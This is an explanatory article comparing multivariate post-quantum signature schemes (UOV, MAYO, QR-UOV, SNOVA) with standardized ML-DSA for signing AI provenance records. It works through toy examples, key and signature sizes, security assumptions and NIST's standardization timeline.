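The signer has to go the other way, from the digest (3, 4) to a solution. A secret set of vectors, the oil subspace *O*, makes this possible because every polynomial in the key gives zero on it. In the toy example, *O* consists of all combinations of (1, 3, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 0, 1). Putting the first vector into p₁ gives 3 + 2 + 2 = 7, and putting it into p₂ gives 1 + 6 = 7, which counts as zero. The second vector and all the combinations also give zero.

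To sign, the signer picks a random vector *v*, say (1, 1, 0, 0), and looks for a vector *o* in *O* such that *v* + *o* solves the equations. Every candidate has the form *a*(1, 3, 1, 0) + *b*(2, 1, 0, 1), so there are only two unknowns, *a* and *b*. Substituting *v* + *o* into the two polynomials gives:

p₁ = 1 + 6a + 4b + 7a² + 14ab + 7b²

p₂ = 1 + 4a + 9b + 7a² + 14ab + 14b²

The coefficients of *a*², *ab* and *b*² are all divisible by 7, so those terms disappear. The signer then solves the two remaining linear equations, 1 + 6*a* + 4*b* = 3 and 1 + 4*a* + 2*b* = 4, modulo 7 and gets *a* = 2 and *b* = 1. This gives *o* = (4, 0, 2, 1) and the signature *v* + *o* = (5, 1, 2, 1), as above.

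The squares disappear for any key built this way. Beullens, Campos and colleagues, in the third-round specification of MAYO, write the general rule as

P(v + o) = P(v) + P′(v, o) + P(o)

where P′ collects the cross terms that contain one entry from *v* and one from *o*. Once the signer has fixed *v*, the first part is a constant and P′ is linear in *o*. The last part is zero because *o* lies in *O*. Since *O* has dimension *m*, the signer faces *m* linear equations in *m* unknowns. For uov-Ip that means 44 equations, which a computer solves by eliminating one unknown at a time, in some tens of thousands of multiplications. A forger who doesn't know *O* has the original 44 quadratic equations in 112 variables.

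Some choices of *v* fail. With *v* = (1, 2, 0, 0) in the toy example, both unknowns cancel out of the first polynomial, so it always equals 2 and cannot equal 3. The signer then draws another *v*. Over a field of 256 elements, about one attempt in 250 fails.

The name comes from an older description by Jacques Patarin, who published the original scheme in 1997. He split the variables into "oil" variables, which never multiply each other, and "vinegar" variables, which multiply each other and the oil variables. A secret change of coordinates then mixes the two kinds, which hides the split in the public key. Fixing the vinegar variables at random leaves equations that are linear in the oil variables.

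Patarin's scheme had equal numbers of oil and vinegar variables, like the toy key, which has four variables and an oil subspace of dimension two. Kipnis and Shamir broke Patarin's scheme in 1998. The unbalanced version of 1999 uses more vinegar variables than oil variables. In uov-Ip, for example, there are 68 vinegar variables and 44 oil variables. NCC Group's tutorial *Demystifying Multivariate Cryptography* (2023) describes the unbalanced version as a slight variation that years of cryptanalysis have not broken.

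### What the salt does

In practice, a UOV signer first draws a salt, a fresh random value of 16 bytes, and hashes it together with the document. A company that signs the same manifest twice therefore solves for two different targets. The signature includes the salt so that the verifier can compute the same hash. The signer also uses the salt, along with a secret seed, to generate *v*.

UOV signatures are so short that a 16-byte salt is a noticeable share of them. The other category 1 set, uov-Is, has 96-byte signatures, which would shrink to 80 bytes without the salt. In *Why does the UOV submission to NIST need a 16 byte salt*, Fluhrer (2026) asked on NIST's mailing list whether the salt was worth the space. Ward Beullens, who helped design UOV and MAYO, answered that it protects the signing device against side-channel attacks, which read secrets from such things as running time or power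 use, and fault attacks, which cause an error during signing and study the result. A signer not concerned about these attacks could drop the salt.

Beullens thinks it would be worse to drop the salt from the hash but still use it to choose *v*. An attacker could then request repeated signatures on one document and collect any number of solutions to the same equations, something nobody can do without the secret key. No known attack uses such a collection, but researchers have hardly looked. Fluhrer thought that signing with no randomness at all would be "asking for a fault attack", since a few faulty signatures could expose a vector in *O*. For provenance records, this matters most in the step-by-step training chain that Liu and Sharma describe, where the signing program runs on computers belonging to the party under audit.

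The schemes also differ in what they do when a signing attempt fails. UOV and MAYO keep the salt and draw a new *v*, while QR-UOV keeps *v* and draws a new salt. Beullens and colleagues acknowledge that QR-UOV's order allows a security proof that does not weaken as the signer issues more signatures. This is a theoretical advantage for a chain of 100,000 signatures, but they know of no attack that the order prevents. Under QR-UOV's order, the number of attempts also depends on the secret *v*, so the signer's running time can leak information, and hiding this takes a lot of computation.

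MAYO's third-round version uses another idea from the 1999 UOV paper. The verifier derives extra linear terms from the hash of the document and the salt, and adds them to the equations. This makes the equations slightly different for every signature, so a forger can't compute a long list of values of *P* in advance and wait for a digest that matches one. The signer's method still works because the added terms are linear, and the extra computation is negligible.

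### Why the public key is large

A quadratic polynomial in *n* variables can have *n* squares and *n*(*n* − 1)/2 products of two different variables, for a total of *n*(*n* + 1)/2 coefficients. The toy polynomials have ten each, several of them zero. A key with *m* polynomials therefore has *mn*(*n* + 1)/2 coefficients, or roughly *mn*²/2. The UOV designers gave this formula in a mailing-list discussion that began with *UOV parameters* (Yang, 2022), a post listing their proposed sizes.

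For uov-Ip the sum is 44 × 112 × 113 / 2 = 278,432 coefficients of one byte each, which matches the size that Open Quantum Safe's *UOV* page lists for the second-round version of the scheme. The signature is 128 bytes, with 112 for its 112 numbers and 16 for the salt.

Most of the key can come from a short seed, because the signer can choose most coefficients freely. In the toy example, the signer first picks the secret *O*, then randomly chooses the coefficients of every product that involves x₁ or x₂. Suppose the resulting terms of p₁ are x₁x₂ + 2x₁x₃ + x₂x₄. On the oil subspace, x₃ equals *a* and x₄ equals *b*, and these terms add up to 5a² + 14ab + 3b². The remaining terms must cancel this sum modulo 7, so they have to be 2x₃² + 4x₄².

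Real keys work the same way. The first *n* − *m* variables correspond to x₁ and x₂, and the last *m* to x₃ and x₄. The table gives the three parts of the uov-Ip key.

| Part | Products it covers | Coefficients | Bytes in uov-Ip | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | two of the first *n* − *m* variables | *m*(*n* − *m*)(*n* − *m* + 1)/2 | 103,224 | public seed |
| P2 | one of the first and one of the last | *m*²(*n* − *m*) | 131,648 | public seed |
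| P3 | two of the last *m* variables | *m*²(*m* + 1)/2 | 43,560 | the signer must publish it |

Bouncy Castle's *Class UOVParameters* documents a compressed key as a 16-byte seed followed by P3. For uov-Ip, the compressed key is 43,576 bytes, less than a sixth the size of the full key. The verifier expands the seed into P1 and P2 before checking a signature.

The compression stops at about *m*³/2 because P3 depends on the secret *O*. The verifier could compute P3 from P1, P2 and *O*, but anyone who has *O* can sign. The signer can regenerate everything from a secret seed, so a uov-Ip secret key takes 32 bytes when compressed, compared with 237,896 bytes when expanded.

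Because key size depends on the cube of *m*, the number of polynomials, keys grow quickly with the security category. The category 5 set, uov-V, has 96 polynomials where uov-Ip has 44, and its compressed key is about ten times as large, at 446,992 bytes. Adding vinegar variables increases key size much less. In August, Ding, Guo and Yang (2026) defended the designers' existing category 1 and 3 sets in *On Memory Effects in PWXL variants* and offered fallback sets in case NIST finds the originals unconvincing. The fallback for uov-Ip raises *n* from 112 to 116 and leaves *m* at 44. By the formulas above, the full key grows by 7% to 298,584 bytes and the signature by 4 bytes, while the compressed key stays the same size.

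### What the security rests on

A forger can try to solve the equations for a particular digest, as if no secret existed, or try a key-recovery attack, which means finding *O*. Finding *O* makes forging any record as easy as signing. UOV's security argument covers both attacks with two assumptions.

The security of unbalanced oil and vinegar (UOV) depends on two assumptions. The first is that nobody with a feasible amount of computing can tell a real public key from a list of quadratic polynomials with random coefficients. Beullens and colleagues call this the Oil and Vinegar assumption. The second is that random quadratic systems of the same dimensions are hard to solve. PROV, a UOV variant designed around a security proof, depends on the same two assumptions.

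If both assumptions hold, UOV signatures are hard to forge. Suppose a program that forges them is given a random system of polynomials instead of a real key. If the program fails, it can be used to tell real keys from random systems, which contradicts the first assumption. If it still works, it solves random systems, which contradicts the second.

A complete proof must also account for the genuine signatures the attacker has seen, which means producing convincing ones without knowing *O*. It does this by treating the hash function as a source of random numbers, picking a random *s*, computing *P*(*s*), and defining the result as the digest of the document with a fresh salt. Ding calls the salt essential for the proof. Beullens and colleagues say that they could do without it for MAYO, but only if the signer uses no randomness. Neither version covers a signer who produces many solutions for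 a single digest, which is why Beullens objected to removing the salt from the hash alone.

The first assumption is that no one can practically distinguish a real key from a random one, although the two do differ. Describing *O* in uov-Ip takes 44 × 68 = 2,992 numbers. For all the polynomials to vanish on *O*, the key has to satisfy 43,560 conditions, one for each coefficient in P3. A random system would almost never satisfy so many conditions for any choice of *O*. Someone with unlimited computing power could therefore tell the keys apart by searching for an oil subspace, which every real key has and a random one almost certainly lacks.

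*The planted tensor problem over finite fields* (2026) studies a closely related question, how hard it is to recover subspaces hidden in random quadratic forms. It compares this to the planted clique problem, in which someone takes a random network, secretly connects every pair of points in one group, and asks you to find the group. The paper finds evidence that recovering the subspaces could take exponential time, but the proportions differ from UOV's, so the evidence does not transfer directly.

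The security proof also leaves open whether detecting a hidden subspace is as hard as finding it. Anyone who finds *O* can tell that a UOV key is not random, but the reverse may not hold. Someone might discover a test that recognises UOV keys without revealing *O*, and then the proof would no longer hold even though no one could forge a signature. Such a result would give a company choosing a signature scheme for fifteen years reason to worry, but it would not in itself invalidate any records.

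### Why NP-hardness is not enough

Descriptions of multivariate schemes often mention that solving systems of quadratic equations over a finite field is NP-hard. The 2023 specification of QR-UOV by Furue, Ikematsu and colleagues states the closely related result that the problem is NP-complete. Roughly, a method that solved every such system quickly would also quickly solve every problem whose answers are quick to check, including scheduling problems and breaking most cryptography. This is reassuring as background, but Ding, who co-designed UOV, notes that it "does not necessarily ensure the security of the systems".

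One reason is that NP-hardness concerns the worst case. Unless P equals NP, no fast method solves every system, but the hard systems might be rare. Another is that a system with far more variables than equations is easy to solve, because the solver has so much freedom. According to Ding, direct solving becomes easy at about *m*²/2 vinegar variables. That would be 968 for uov-Ip, which has 68.

A second reason is that each UOV key contains a hidden subspace, so it is not an arbitrary system of equations. The balanced scheme of 1997 also used quadratic equations over a finite field, which are NP-hard to solve in general, but Kipnis and Shamir broke it about a year later. They did not need to solve the equations, because the subspace was easy to find when the amounts of oil and vinegar were equal.

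Finally, NP-hardness describes how the work grows as systems get larger, but a signer needs to know how much work one particular size takes. Whether solving 44 equations in 112 variables takes 2¹⁴³ steps or 2¹⁰⁰ depends on the best known algorithms. RSA has resisted ordinary computers since the 1970s, although nobody has shown that factoring is NP-hard and most researchers doubt that it is. The case for UOV's security similarly rests on decades of failed attempts to find *O*.

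### How the structured variants shrink the key

MAYO, QR-UOV and SNOVA keep UOV's basic idea but aim to shrink P3, which has *m*³/2 coefficients in UOV. Beullens writes that such variants reduce the key "at the cost of new security assumptions". NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* page lists the specifications of all three along with UOV's. Beullens is on the UOV and MAYO teams, and Ding is on the UOV and SNOVA teams.

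**QR-UOV** makes the numbers in the key repeat in a regular pattern. It treats each polynomial as a square table of coefficients and divides the table into small blocks. Each block represents multiplication by an element of a quotient ring, which consists of polynomials in one variable reduced by a fixed polynomial, much as whole numbers are reduced modulo 7. For example, if *x*² is replaced by −1, multiplication by *a* + *bx* corresponds to the 2 × 2 block with rows (*a*, −*b*) and (*b*, *a*), so two numbers determine all four entries.

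QR-UOV's main category 1 parameter set uses 3 × 3 blocks, each determined by three numbers. *QUISA* (2026), a paper on hardware for QR-UOV, gives the set as *q* = 127, with 156 vinegar variables and 54 equations. The 54 oil variables make 18 blocks, so P3 needs 54 × (18 × 19 / 2) × 3 = 27,702 numbers of seven bits each. With a 16-byte seed, that comes to 24,255 bytes. Without blocks, the same field and number of equations would take about 70,000 bytes. A signature takes 200 bytes.

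The additional assumption is that the repetition doesn't help an attacker search for *O* or solve the equations directly. This isn't obvious, because anyone can read the 210 variables as 70 variables over a larger field with 127³, or about two million, elements. The designers therefore have to choose sizes that are safe on both readings. The reducing polynomial also matters, because if it has factors, the ring splits into smaller rings that an attacker may be able to treat separately. Furue, Ikematsu and colleagues found in *A New Variant of Unbalanced Oil and Vinegar Using Quotient Ring* that security depends on whether the ring is a field, which it is only when the polynomial has no factors.

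**MAYO** leaves the coefficients unstructured and shrinks the oil subspace from dimension *m*, as in UOV, to a smaller dimension *o*, so P3 needs only about *mo*²/2 coefficients. One category 1 parameter set in the third-round specification has 64 equations in 86 variables over a field of 16 elements, with *o* = 13. P3 then has 64 × 13 × 14 / 2 = 5,824 coefficients of half a byte each, and the compressed key is 2,928 bytes. The compressed key for Uov-Is, which also has 64 equations over a field of 16 elements, is 66,576 bytes.

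A smaller subspace is also harder to find, so MAYO can use 86 variables where uov-Is uses 160. Beullens and colleagues compare this to hiding a smaller needle in a smaller haystack. But the ordinary way of signing no longer works, because the signer has 64 linear equations and only 13 unknowns.

MAYO solves this by "whipping" *P* into a larger map that takes several vectors at once, five in this parameter set. The larger map evaluates *P* on each vector and P′ on each pair, multiplies each of the 15 results by a fixed public matrix, and adds them up. It gives zero whenever all five vectors lie in *O*. The signer picks five random vectors and solves for five oil vectors, which supply 5 × 13 = 65 unknowns for the 64 equations. The signature is longer because it has to contain all five vectors. At 86 half-bytes each they take 215 bytes, and a 24-byte salt brings the total to 239, about two and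 a half times the length of a uov-Is signature.

MAYO still assumes that the public key looks random, now with a smaller *O*. It also assumes that the whipped map is about as hard to solve as a random map of the same size. The whipped map would not be random even if *P* were, because the verifier builds all of it from one small *P* and 15 public matrices. In the second-round version, the order of these matrices produced a pattern that slightly sped up one type of forgery. The third-round version reorders them to remove the pattern, without increasing size or reducing speed.

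**SNOVA** has the smallest keys of the three and the most structure. Wang, Chou and colleagues, in *A Note on the SNOVA Security*, describe it as UOV over a noncommutative ring, whose elements here are small matrices, so the order of multiplication matters. In one category 1 parameter set from the second round, a signature consists of 29 matrices of size 4 × 4 over the field of 16 elements. Each matrix equation is equivalent to 16 ordinary equations, so the set's five give 80.

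The key needs to describe only five quadratic maps to produce those 80 equations. P3 therefore holds 5 × 5 × 5 matrices of 16 entries each, which take 1,000 bytes, and the compressed key is 1,016 bytes. An ordinary UOV key with 80 equations over the same field would need about 130,000 bytes. The signature takes 248 bytes.

To get 80 usefully different equations from only five maps, the verifier multiplies the maps on either side by many fixed matrices and adds the results. Wang, Chou and colleagues explain in *Round 2 SNOVA Update* that the signer draws the entries of *O* only from combinations of powers of one public matrix *S*. These combinations commute with one another, and the verifier's innermost multiplications use matrices from the same set, so they preserve the zeros on *O* and the signer can still solve linear equations.

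An attacker can use the same property. Multiplying the public maps by powers of *S* yields more quadratic forms that vanish on *O*, so each map in the key reveals more about the secret than a UOV polynomial would. SNOVA's security rests on the assumption that this extra information doesn't help enough to matter, and that the scrambled equations are as hard to solve as random ones. *Exploiting SNOVA's Structure in the Wedge Product Attack* (Le, Bros and colleagues, 2025) has already cast doubt on this assumption by reporting an attack on every second-round parameter set.

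The SNOVA team has since been reworking the design. Over a field with an odd number of elements, the matrices in the key can be symmetric, so the signer publishes little more than half of each. A preliminary parameter set from September 2025, over a field of 23 elements, has a 616-byte public key. *Reformulating the SNOVA Signature Scheme* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2026) then restated the scheme in a form that gives designers more freedom in choosing such parameters. Symmetry also leaves an attacker fewer of the extra forms that Le and colleagues' type of attack needs. However, it adds more structure to the scheme, and the team listed "further cryptanalysis is needed" as the drawback of the 616-byte set.

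## The case for multivariate signatures

Once a verifier holds a UOV public key, each signature adds little data. The smallest category 1 UOV signature is 96 bytes, compared with 64 for one on the P-256 curve and 2,420 for the smallest version of ML-DSA. Checking it takes a fraction of a millisecond. UOV is also old, and its mathematics has no known connection to lattices. This combination is attractive for some AI records, and it largely explains why NIST has kept four multivariate schemes under evaluation despite a series of damaging attacks.

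### Small, fast and old

*QR-UOV performance data and supplementary evaluation* (Amagasa, 2026) lists 240,000 clock cycles to verify a uov-Ip signature with a compressed key on Intel's Skylake processors, 250,000 for the second-round version of MAYO and 460,000 for QR-UOV. At three billion cycles a second, 240,000 cycles take 80 microseconds, so one processor core could check 100,000 signatures in eight seconds. Part of that time is spent expanding the key from its seed. A verifier who keeps the expanded key avoids this work, and *NIST Narrows the Field* (2026), an article on a specialist security site, puts UOV verification in the tens of thousands of cycles.

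Beullens, Campos and colleagues write that the oil-and-vinegar idea "has withstood the test of time remarkably well". Yang, who also works on UOV, called it "the most venerable" signature scheme outside the lattice family. Designers have an interest in saying so, but people who attack UOV agree. In *Extending the Applicability of Algebraic Key Recovery Attacks*, Ikematsu and Furue (2026) write that it has resisted various attacks for more than two decades, although both also belong to the QR-UOV team. In *Basics of Multivariate-based Cryptography (UOV scheme)*, Le-Thai (2023) writes that researchers have broken many variants of UOV but not the original.

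UOV itself has the long record, but Beullens introduced MAYO only in 2022, and the extra structure in MAYO, QR-UOV and SNOVA has had a few years of scrutiny at most. Researchers have not studied UOV steadily either. The attack that lowered the strength of several UOV parameter sets appeared in 2025, 26 years after the scheme, when NIST's evaluation had drawn more people to the subject. The record is therefore good evidence that nobody has found a general shortcut to the secret subspace, but much weaker evidence that a particular key size is large enough.

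### Which AI records would gain

*NIST Narrows the Field* recommends UOV for systems that check many signatures and can store the public key once. The article is about computing in general, but its advice fits Liu and Sharma's step-by-step training chain because auditors can get the chain's single public key before the run begins.

UOV would also suit hardware reports, which use a separate key for every chip, if a server inside the cluster countersigned them with a single key. The server would first check each chip's certificates and reports, and auditors would already hold its UOV key. If 10,000 chips reported every hour for a hundred days, the UOV signatures on those 24 million reports would fill 2.3 gigabytes, compared with 58 gigabytes for the smallest ML-DSA parameter set. However, the auditors would have to trust the server instead of checking every chip themselves.

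A company that can afford 10,000 AI chips could handle either total. The server could also combine each hour's reports into a tree of digests and sign only the top, which would cut the number of signatures from 24 million to 2,400 under any algorithm. Short signatures matter more when a report is sent on its own, because it then needs its own copy of the signature. For example, servers running Roughtime, an internet protocol that tells devices the time securely, already sign many replies at once, but each reply must still include a copy of the signature to authenticate about 64 bits of time. On NIST's mailing list, Watson Ladd argued that ML-DSA would make the replies so large that Roughtime would probably have to abandon the lightweight transport it uses.

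An AI record has the same problem if it leaves a secure facility through a deliberately narrow link, or if a small security chip has to check it. Batching also leaves the latest entries unsigned until the batch closes, so a dishonest trainer could rewrite them before then. Signing each training step immediately removes that opportunity.

### Why unrelated mathematics helps

The security of ML-DSA and FN-DSA, a second signature scheme that NIST has selected but not finished standardizing, depends on the hardness of structured lattice problems. A fast method for solving those problems could make both schemes forgeable at once. Anthropic's November result fell well short of that, but it showed that estimates of lattice security can still change. A multivariate signature would very probably remain secure if lattice schemes were broken, because finding a hidden oil subspace and finding a short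 lattice vector are, as far as anyone knows, separate problems.

This argument supports adding a multivariate signature to a lattice one, not replacing the lattice one. Suppose, for illustration, that ML-DSA has a 5% chance of being broken by 2040 and UOV a 20% chance. If the two events are independent, there is a 1% chance that both signatures on a record that carries them will be broken by then. A company that replaces ML-DSA with UOV would raise its risk from 5% to 20%.

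Breaks of different signature families may not be fully independent. The AI systems now finding weaknesses in older cryptography can search every family, so several could be broken within a few years of each other. The four multivariate candidates also give little protection against each other's failure, because they all hide an oil subspace in the public key. MQOM, an MPC-in-the-head candidate, relies on the difficulty of solving random quadratic equations and hides no subspace. It would therefore survive a break of UOV's hidden structure, though its signatures are much larger.

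SLH-DSA, which is hash-based, also offers mathematical variety today. Its signature of 7,856 bytes or more is no burden for a released model, and signing with both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA gives the company all the variety it needs. Diversity is a reason to choose multivariate schemes only where hash-based signatures are too large or too slow, as in the dense streams of small records described above.

### NIST's search for more signatures

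NIST began its post-quantum standardisation process in December 2016. In July 2022 it chose three signature schemes: Dilithium and Falcon, which became ML-DSA and FN-DSA, and SPHINCS+, which became SLH-DSA. Rainbow, a multivariate scheme, was a finalist until Beullens published an attack that ruled it out. That left SPHINCS+ as the only choice not based on lattices. In the NIST slides *NIST Standardization of Additional Signature Schemes*, Moody praised the "solid security" of SPHINCS+ but called its performance "not great".

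NIST announced in the same month that it would look for more signature schemes, and it issued the formal call in September. The main aim, quoted in ISARA's *NIST's Post-Quantum Signature On-Ramp Process*, was to find "general-purpose signature schemes that are not based on structured lattices". A new lattice scheme would have to "significantly outperform" the two that NIST had already picked, or add substantial security. According to Project Eleven's *Nine schemes advance to Round 3 of NIST's Additional Digital Signatures process* (2026), every other entry needed at least one large performance advantage over SPHINCS+. Moody's slides mention an interest in short signatures and fast verification, and include the line "The more mature the scheme, the better."

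UOV fits this description closely. Yang's team posted its parameters to NIST's mailing list in June 2022, citing the break of Rainbow and saying that it expected the new call to emphasize long-standing schemes.

NIST received fifty submissions by the deadline of 1 June 2023 and accepted forty. Le-Thai counts seven based on UOV. In October 2024 NIST cut the field to 14, including four multivariate schemes (NIST, 2024), and 18 months later it cut the field to nine. The second cut kept all four multivariate schemes and removed both remaining code-based schemes.

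The multivariate schemes' survival surprised some observers, since three of the four had lost security during the second round. Heiser (2025), in *Thoughts about Cloudflare's "State of the post-quantum internet in 2025"*, had called the attacks "alarming". Alagic and colleagues explain NIST's reasoning in its report on the round, IR 8610, and *NIST Narrows the Field* summarises it. No attack had broken the UOV construction itself. The attacks relied on particular parameter choices, especially fields whose size is a power of two, and every scheme still had unbroken parameter sets. If the designers can find secure parameters, the schemes would offer fast verification and signatures close in size to those of elliptic curves. NIST also wanted an alternative in case lattice schemes fail and the MPC-in-the-head schemes prove too slow for some uses.

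NIST doesn't automatically disqualify a scheme because of a published attack. In its *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, it asked for more attacks, because earlier ones had guided its choices and led designers to correct mistakes in schemes that later became standards. Attacks that reduce a scheme's strength by some bits are normal at this stage. Prospective users should worry about a scheme that needs a new repair every year, and the four schemes differ a good deal in this respect. QR-UOV came through the second round without losing any strength. NIST referred to SNOVA's "concerning history of cryptanalysis" and judged that it had not yet "reached a stable form". SNOVA's designers, Wang, Chou and colleagues (2025), acknowledge in *On the Security of Round 2 SNOVA* that its heavy structure gives it the "largest attack surface" of the four.

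### When a standard could arrive

NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) gives the third round about two years and schedules a conference for late spring or early summer 2027. In IR 8610, NIST expects a longer timeline for the multivariate schemes and is "unlikely to standardize them without a further round of evaluation". The cryptographer John Mattsson pointed to that sentence in his reply to NIST's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026). He asked whether the other families might be standardized without a further round, and guessed that NIST had the MPC-in-the-head schemes in mind.

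NIST's past pace gives a rough date for a multivariate standard. The third round should end around the middle of 2028. If a fourth takes 18 months, as the second did, NIST would choose a multivariate scheme at the end of 2029. ML-DSA took two more years to go from selection to published standard, and the same delay would mean the end of 2031. FN-DSA, which NIST selected on the same day as ML-DSA, has taken much longer, and in May 2026 *NIST Narrows the Field* still gave 2027 as the expected date for its final version. The same article puts the first standards from the new process between 2028 and 2030 on optimistic assumptions, and the multivariate schemes will probably come later than that, which is too late for a company signing records now.

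### Signing before there is a standard

A company that signs a record with UOV or MAYO in December 2026 is using a scheme that few people have the software to check and that its designers may still change. For the third round, Beullens and colleagues changed both of MAYO's category 1 parameter sets. They had settled on 82 variables for one set, but days before the deadline they raised the number to 86 because two researchers had privately told them of a new attack. They also added the linear terms to the equation that a verifier checks. A signature from second-round software will therefore fail in third-round software even if nobody has altered the record, and a court in 2040 might mistake that failure for evidence of tampering.

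According to Project Eleven, NIST has warned that significant changes may show that a scheme isn't mature enough to standardise. A team that learns of a new attack therefore has to choose between fixing the scheme, which may make it look immature, and leaving the weakness in place.

The shortage of verifiers is easier to deal with. Open Quantum Safe's permissively licensed library already includes the second-round version of UOV, from February 2025. A company could store the specification, source code and a few test signatures with the record, and list them in the signed manifest. Verification is also simple enough that an expert witness could write a verifier from the specification alone, without relying on old software. Archiving does not help if a regulator or auditor accepts only approved algorithms, because NIST has not approved any multivariate scheme.

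Adding UOV as a second signature avoids most of the difficulty. Everyone can check the ML-DSA signature, and those with the software can check the UOV signature as well. If someone breaks UOV, or NIST drops it, the record is still as secure as one signed with ML-DSA alone. If lattice cryptography is broken first, the UOV signature is still evidence a court can use, provided that the company made clear from the start that all its records carry both signatures. The second signature adds about a hundred bytes to each record, and the company has one large public key to publish and preserve.

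The other way to use a candidate is in a closed system, where a fixed group of parties agree on one version of the software and change it only together. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security expects ML-DSA to serve nearly all applications and SLH-DSA or FN-DSA to cover most of the rest, and a closed system is one of the few places where an unusual choice does no harm to outsiders. If the signer and the verifiers all trust one another, they can share a secret key and attach a message authentication code instead of a signature. This is a keyed digest of about 32 bytes that is faster than any signature and rests on older and better-understood cryptography. But anyone who can check such a code can also forge one, so UOV is worth using only when the verifiers must not be able to forge, as with a developer, its auditor and a regulator who all watch the same training run, or two governments that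 monitor each other's clusters.

In that setting, the parties could fix one parameter set for the whole run, and the developer could close the chain at the end by signing a digest of all its entries with a standard algorithm and getting a timestamp. The UOV signatures would then protect the entries during the months of training, and the final signature and timestamp would protect them in the years after.

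## The case for signature standards already in force

A company that signs a model in December 2026 can choose among four post-quantum schemes with finished US standards. NIST approved LMS and XMSS in 2020 and standardized ML-DSA and SLH-DSA in August 2024. Governments will soon require such schemes, so a court in 2040 should have little trouble finding software to verify the signature. The company also won't have to explain to a judge why it signed with a candidate scheme that NIST later changed or dropped.

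People who accept this argument disagree about which standard to use. Some would sign everything with ML-DSA, which has by far the widest support. Others would sign the longest-lived records with a hash-based scheme, because its security depends on the weakest assumption, and would accept larger signatures or stricter record-keeping. FN-DSA is not yet an option because NIST had not finished it as of May 2026.

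### How ML-DSA works

ML-DSA hides its secret in linear equations that contain small unknown errors. Without the errors, the equations would be easy to solve even with thousands of unknowns, but the errors make them very hard.

Take a toy key with a single equation, modulo 1,009. The public key is *A* = 345 and *t* = 691. The signer's secret is a pair of small numbers, *s* = 2 and *e* = 1, chosen so that *t* = *A* × *s* + *e*. To sign a manifest, the signer:

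1. picks a random mask *y* between −50 and 50, say 17, and computes *A* × *y*, which leaves 820;
2. keeps only the hundreds digit, 8, and hashes it together with the manifest to get a small challenge *c*, say 3;
3. publishes *c* and *z* = *y* + *c* × *s*, which is 17 + 6 = 23.

The verifier doesn't know *y* but can compute *A* × *z* − *c* × *t*. This is 7,935 − 2,073 = 5,862, which reduces to 817 under the modulus. The hundreds digit is 8, and hashing 8 with the manifest gives 3, the challenge in the signature, so the verifier accepts. The result differs from 820 by *c* × *e* = 3, but dropping the last two digits removes the difference.

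A forger has to commit to a hundreds digit before learning the challenge, then find a *z* that fits both. The verifier rejects any *z* outside a narrow range, because otherwise the forger could divide by *A*. Finding a small enough *z* without knowing *s* is hard, at least at the sizes used in practice.

Some correctly computed signatures would reveal the secret. A *z* of 56 is possible only if the mask is at its limit of 50 and *c* × *s* is 6, so anyone who saw it would know that *s* is 2. The signer therefore discards any *z* above 44 or below −44 and starts again with a new mask. Within that range, every *z* is equally likely whatever the secret is, provided that *c* is at most 3 and *s* at most 2. The signer also starts again if the small error would change the hundreds digit. For ML-DSA-65, the middle version, signing takes about five attempts on average.

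The real scheme replaces each number with a polynomial that has 256 coefficients modulo 8,380,417. In ML-DSA-65, *A* is a 6 × 5 table of these polynomials and *s* has 1,280 coefficients between −4 and 4. The best known attacks turn the equations into a lattice and look for an unusually short vector in it.

ML-DSA's security also assumes that nobody will find a way to exploit the repetition that comes from using polynomials. Multiplying by a polynomial is the same as multiplying by a 256 × 256 block of numbers that one row determines, much like the blocks in QR-UOV. Written out in full, *A* would have almost two million entries, all determined by 7,680 numbers. This repetition makes ML-DSA fast.

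### Formats, software and hardware

Standards bodies have now added ML-DSA to most of the file formats used for signed records. *ML-DSA for JSON Object Signing and Encryption* (Prorock and Steele, 2026), published in May as RFC 9964, covers the format behind many web login tokens and its compact binary counterpart. *Use of the ML-DSA Signature Algorithm in the Cryptographic Message Syntax (CMS)* (Salter, Raine and Van Geest, 2025) covers the format behind signed email and many timestamping services. RFC 9881 covers certificates, which matter most for model signing because the OpenSSF bundles can carry them.

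OpenSSL, the open-source library that much of the internet uses for encryption, has included all three versions of ML-DSA since release 3.5, according to OpenSSL's *EVP_SIGNATURE-ML-DSA*. This may be the best single argument for using ML-DSA for a record that has to last fifteen years, because millions of machines will have a working verifier, and some of those copies will survive even if the company, the signing service and the original tool do not.

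| Version | Security category | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Shortest suitable SHA-2 digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-DSA-44 | 2 | 1,312 | 2,420 | SHA-256 |
| ML-DSA-65 | 3 | 1,952 | 3,309 | SHA-384 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 5 | 2,592 | 4,627 | SHA-512 |

The sizes come from Prorock and Steele and the digests from Salter and colleagues, who point out that a signed digest is only as secure as the weaker of the signature and the hash function. Model manifests usually contain SHA-256 digests, so a company that moves to ML-DSA-87 without changing the digests in its manifests gets less than category 5 security.

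In practice the gap is narrow. Only someone who can prepare two models with the same digest before the signing could exploit it, and with SHA-256 that would still take about 2¹²⁸ steps. Matching the digest of an existing weight file would take an outsider about 2²⁵⁶ steps. But in a provenance dispute the suspect may be the signer, who has the chance to prepare such a pair, so a company that wants the full strength should lengthen the digests when it changes the signature.

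Signing hardware is starting to support ML-DSA. Amazon's key-management service, which keeps customers' keys inside tamper-resistant modules, began to offer it in June 2025. Sending data to such modules is slow, and Salter and colleagues describe two ways to avoid sending a whole file. The signer can send a short set of attributes that includes the file's digest, or can compute a 64-byte summary called μ outside the module and send only that. A company needs one of these methods to sign a 100-gigabyte archive directly, but hardly needs either to sign a manifest.

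Prorock and Steele have the signer store ML-DSA secret keys as a 32-byte seed instead of the expanded form, which takes 4,032 bytes for ML-DSA-65. Using one short format makes it easier to move keys between products. The seed is also easy to copy, and anyone who copies it can forge every later record, so there is a strong case for keeping it inside a module.

Even a module can leak through side-channel and fault attacks, which Salter and colleagues call an active area of research for ML-DSA. By default, the signer mixes fresh randomness with random data stored in the key, which helps if either source is faulty. ML-DSA also has a deterministic mode without the fresh randomness, but Salter and colleagues advise against it wherever an attacker might get near the device. That advice applies to Liu and Sharma's step-by-step training chain.

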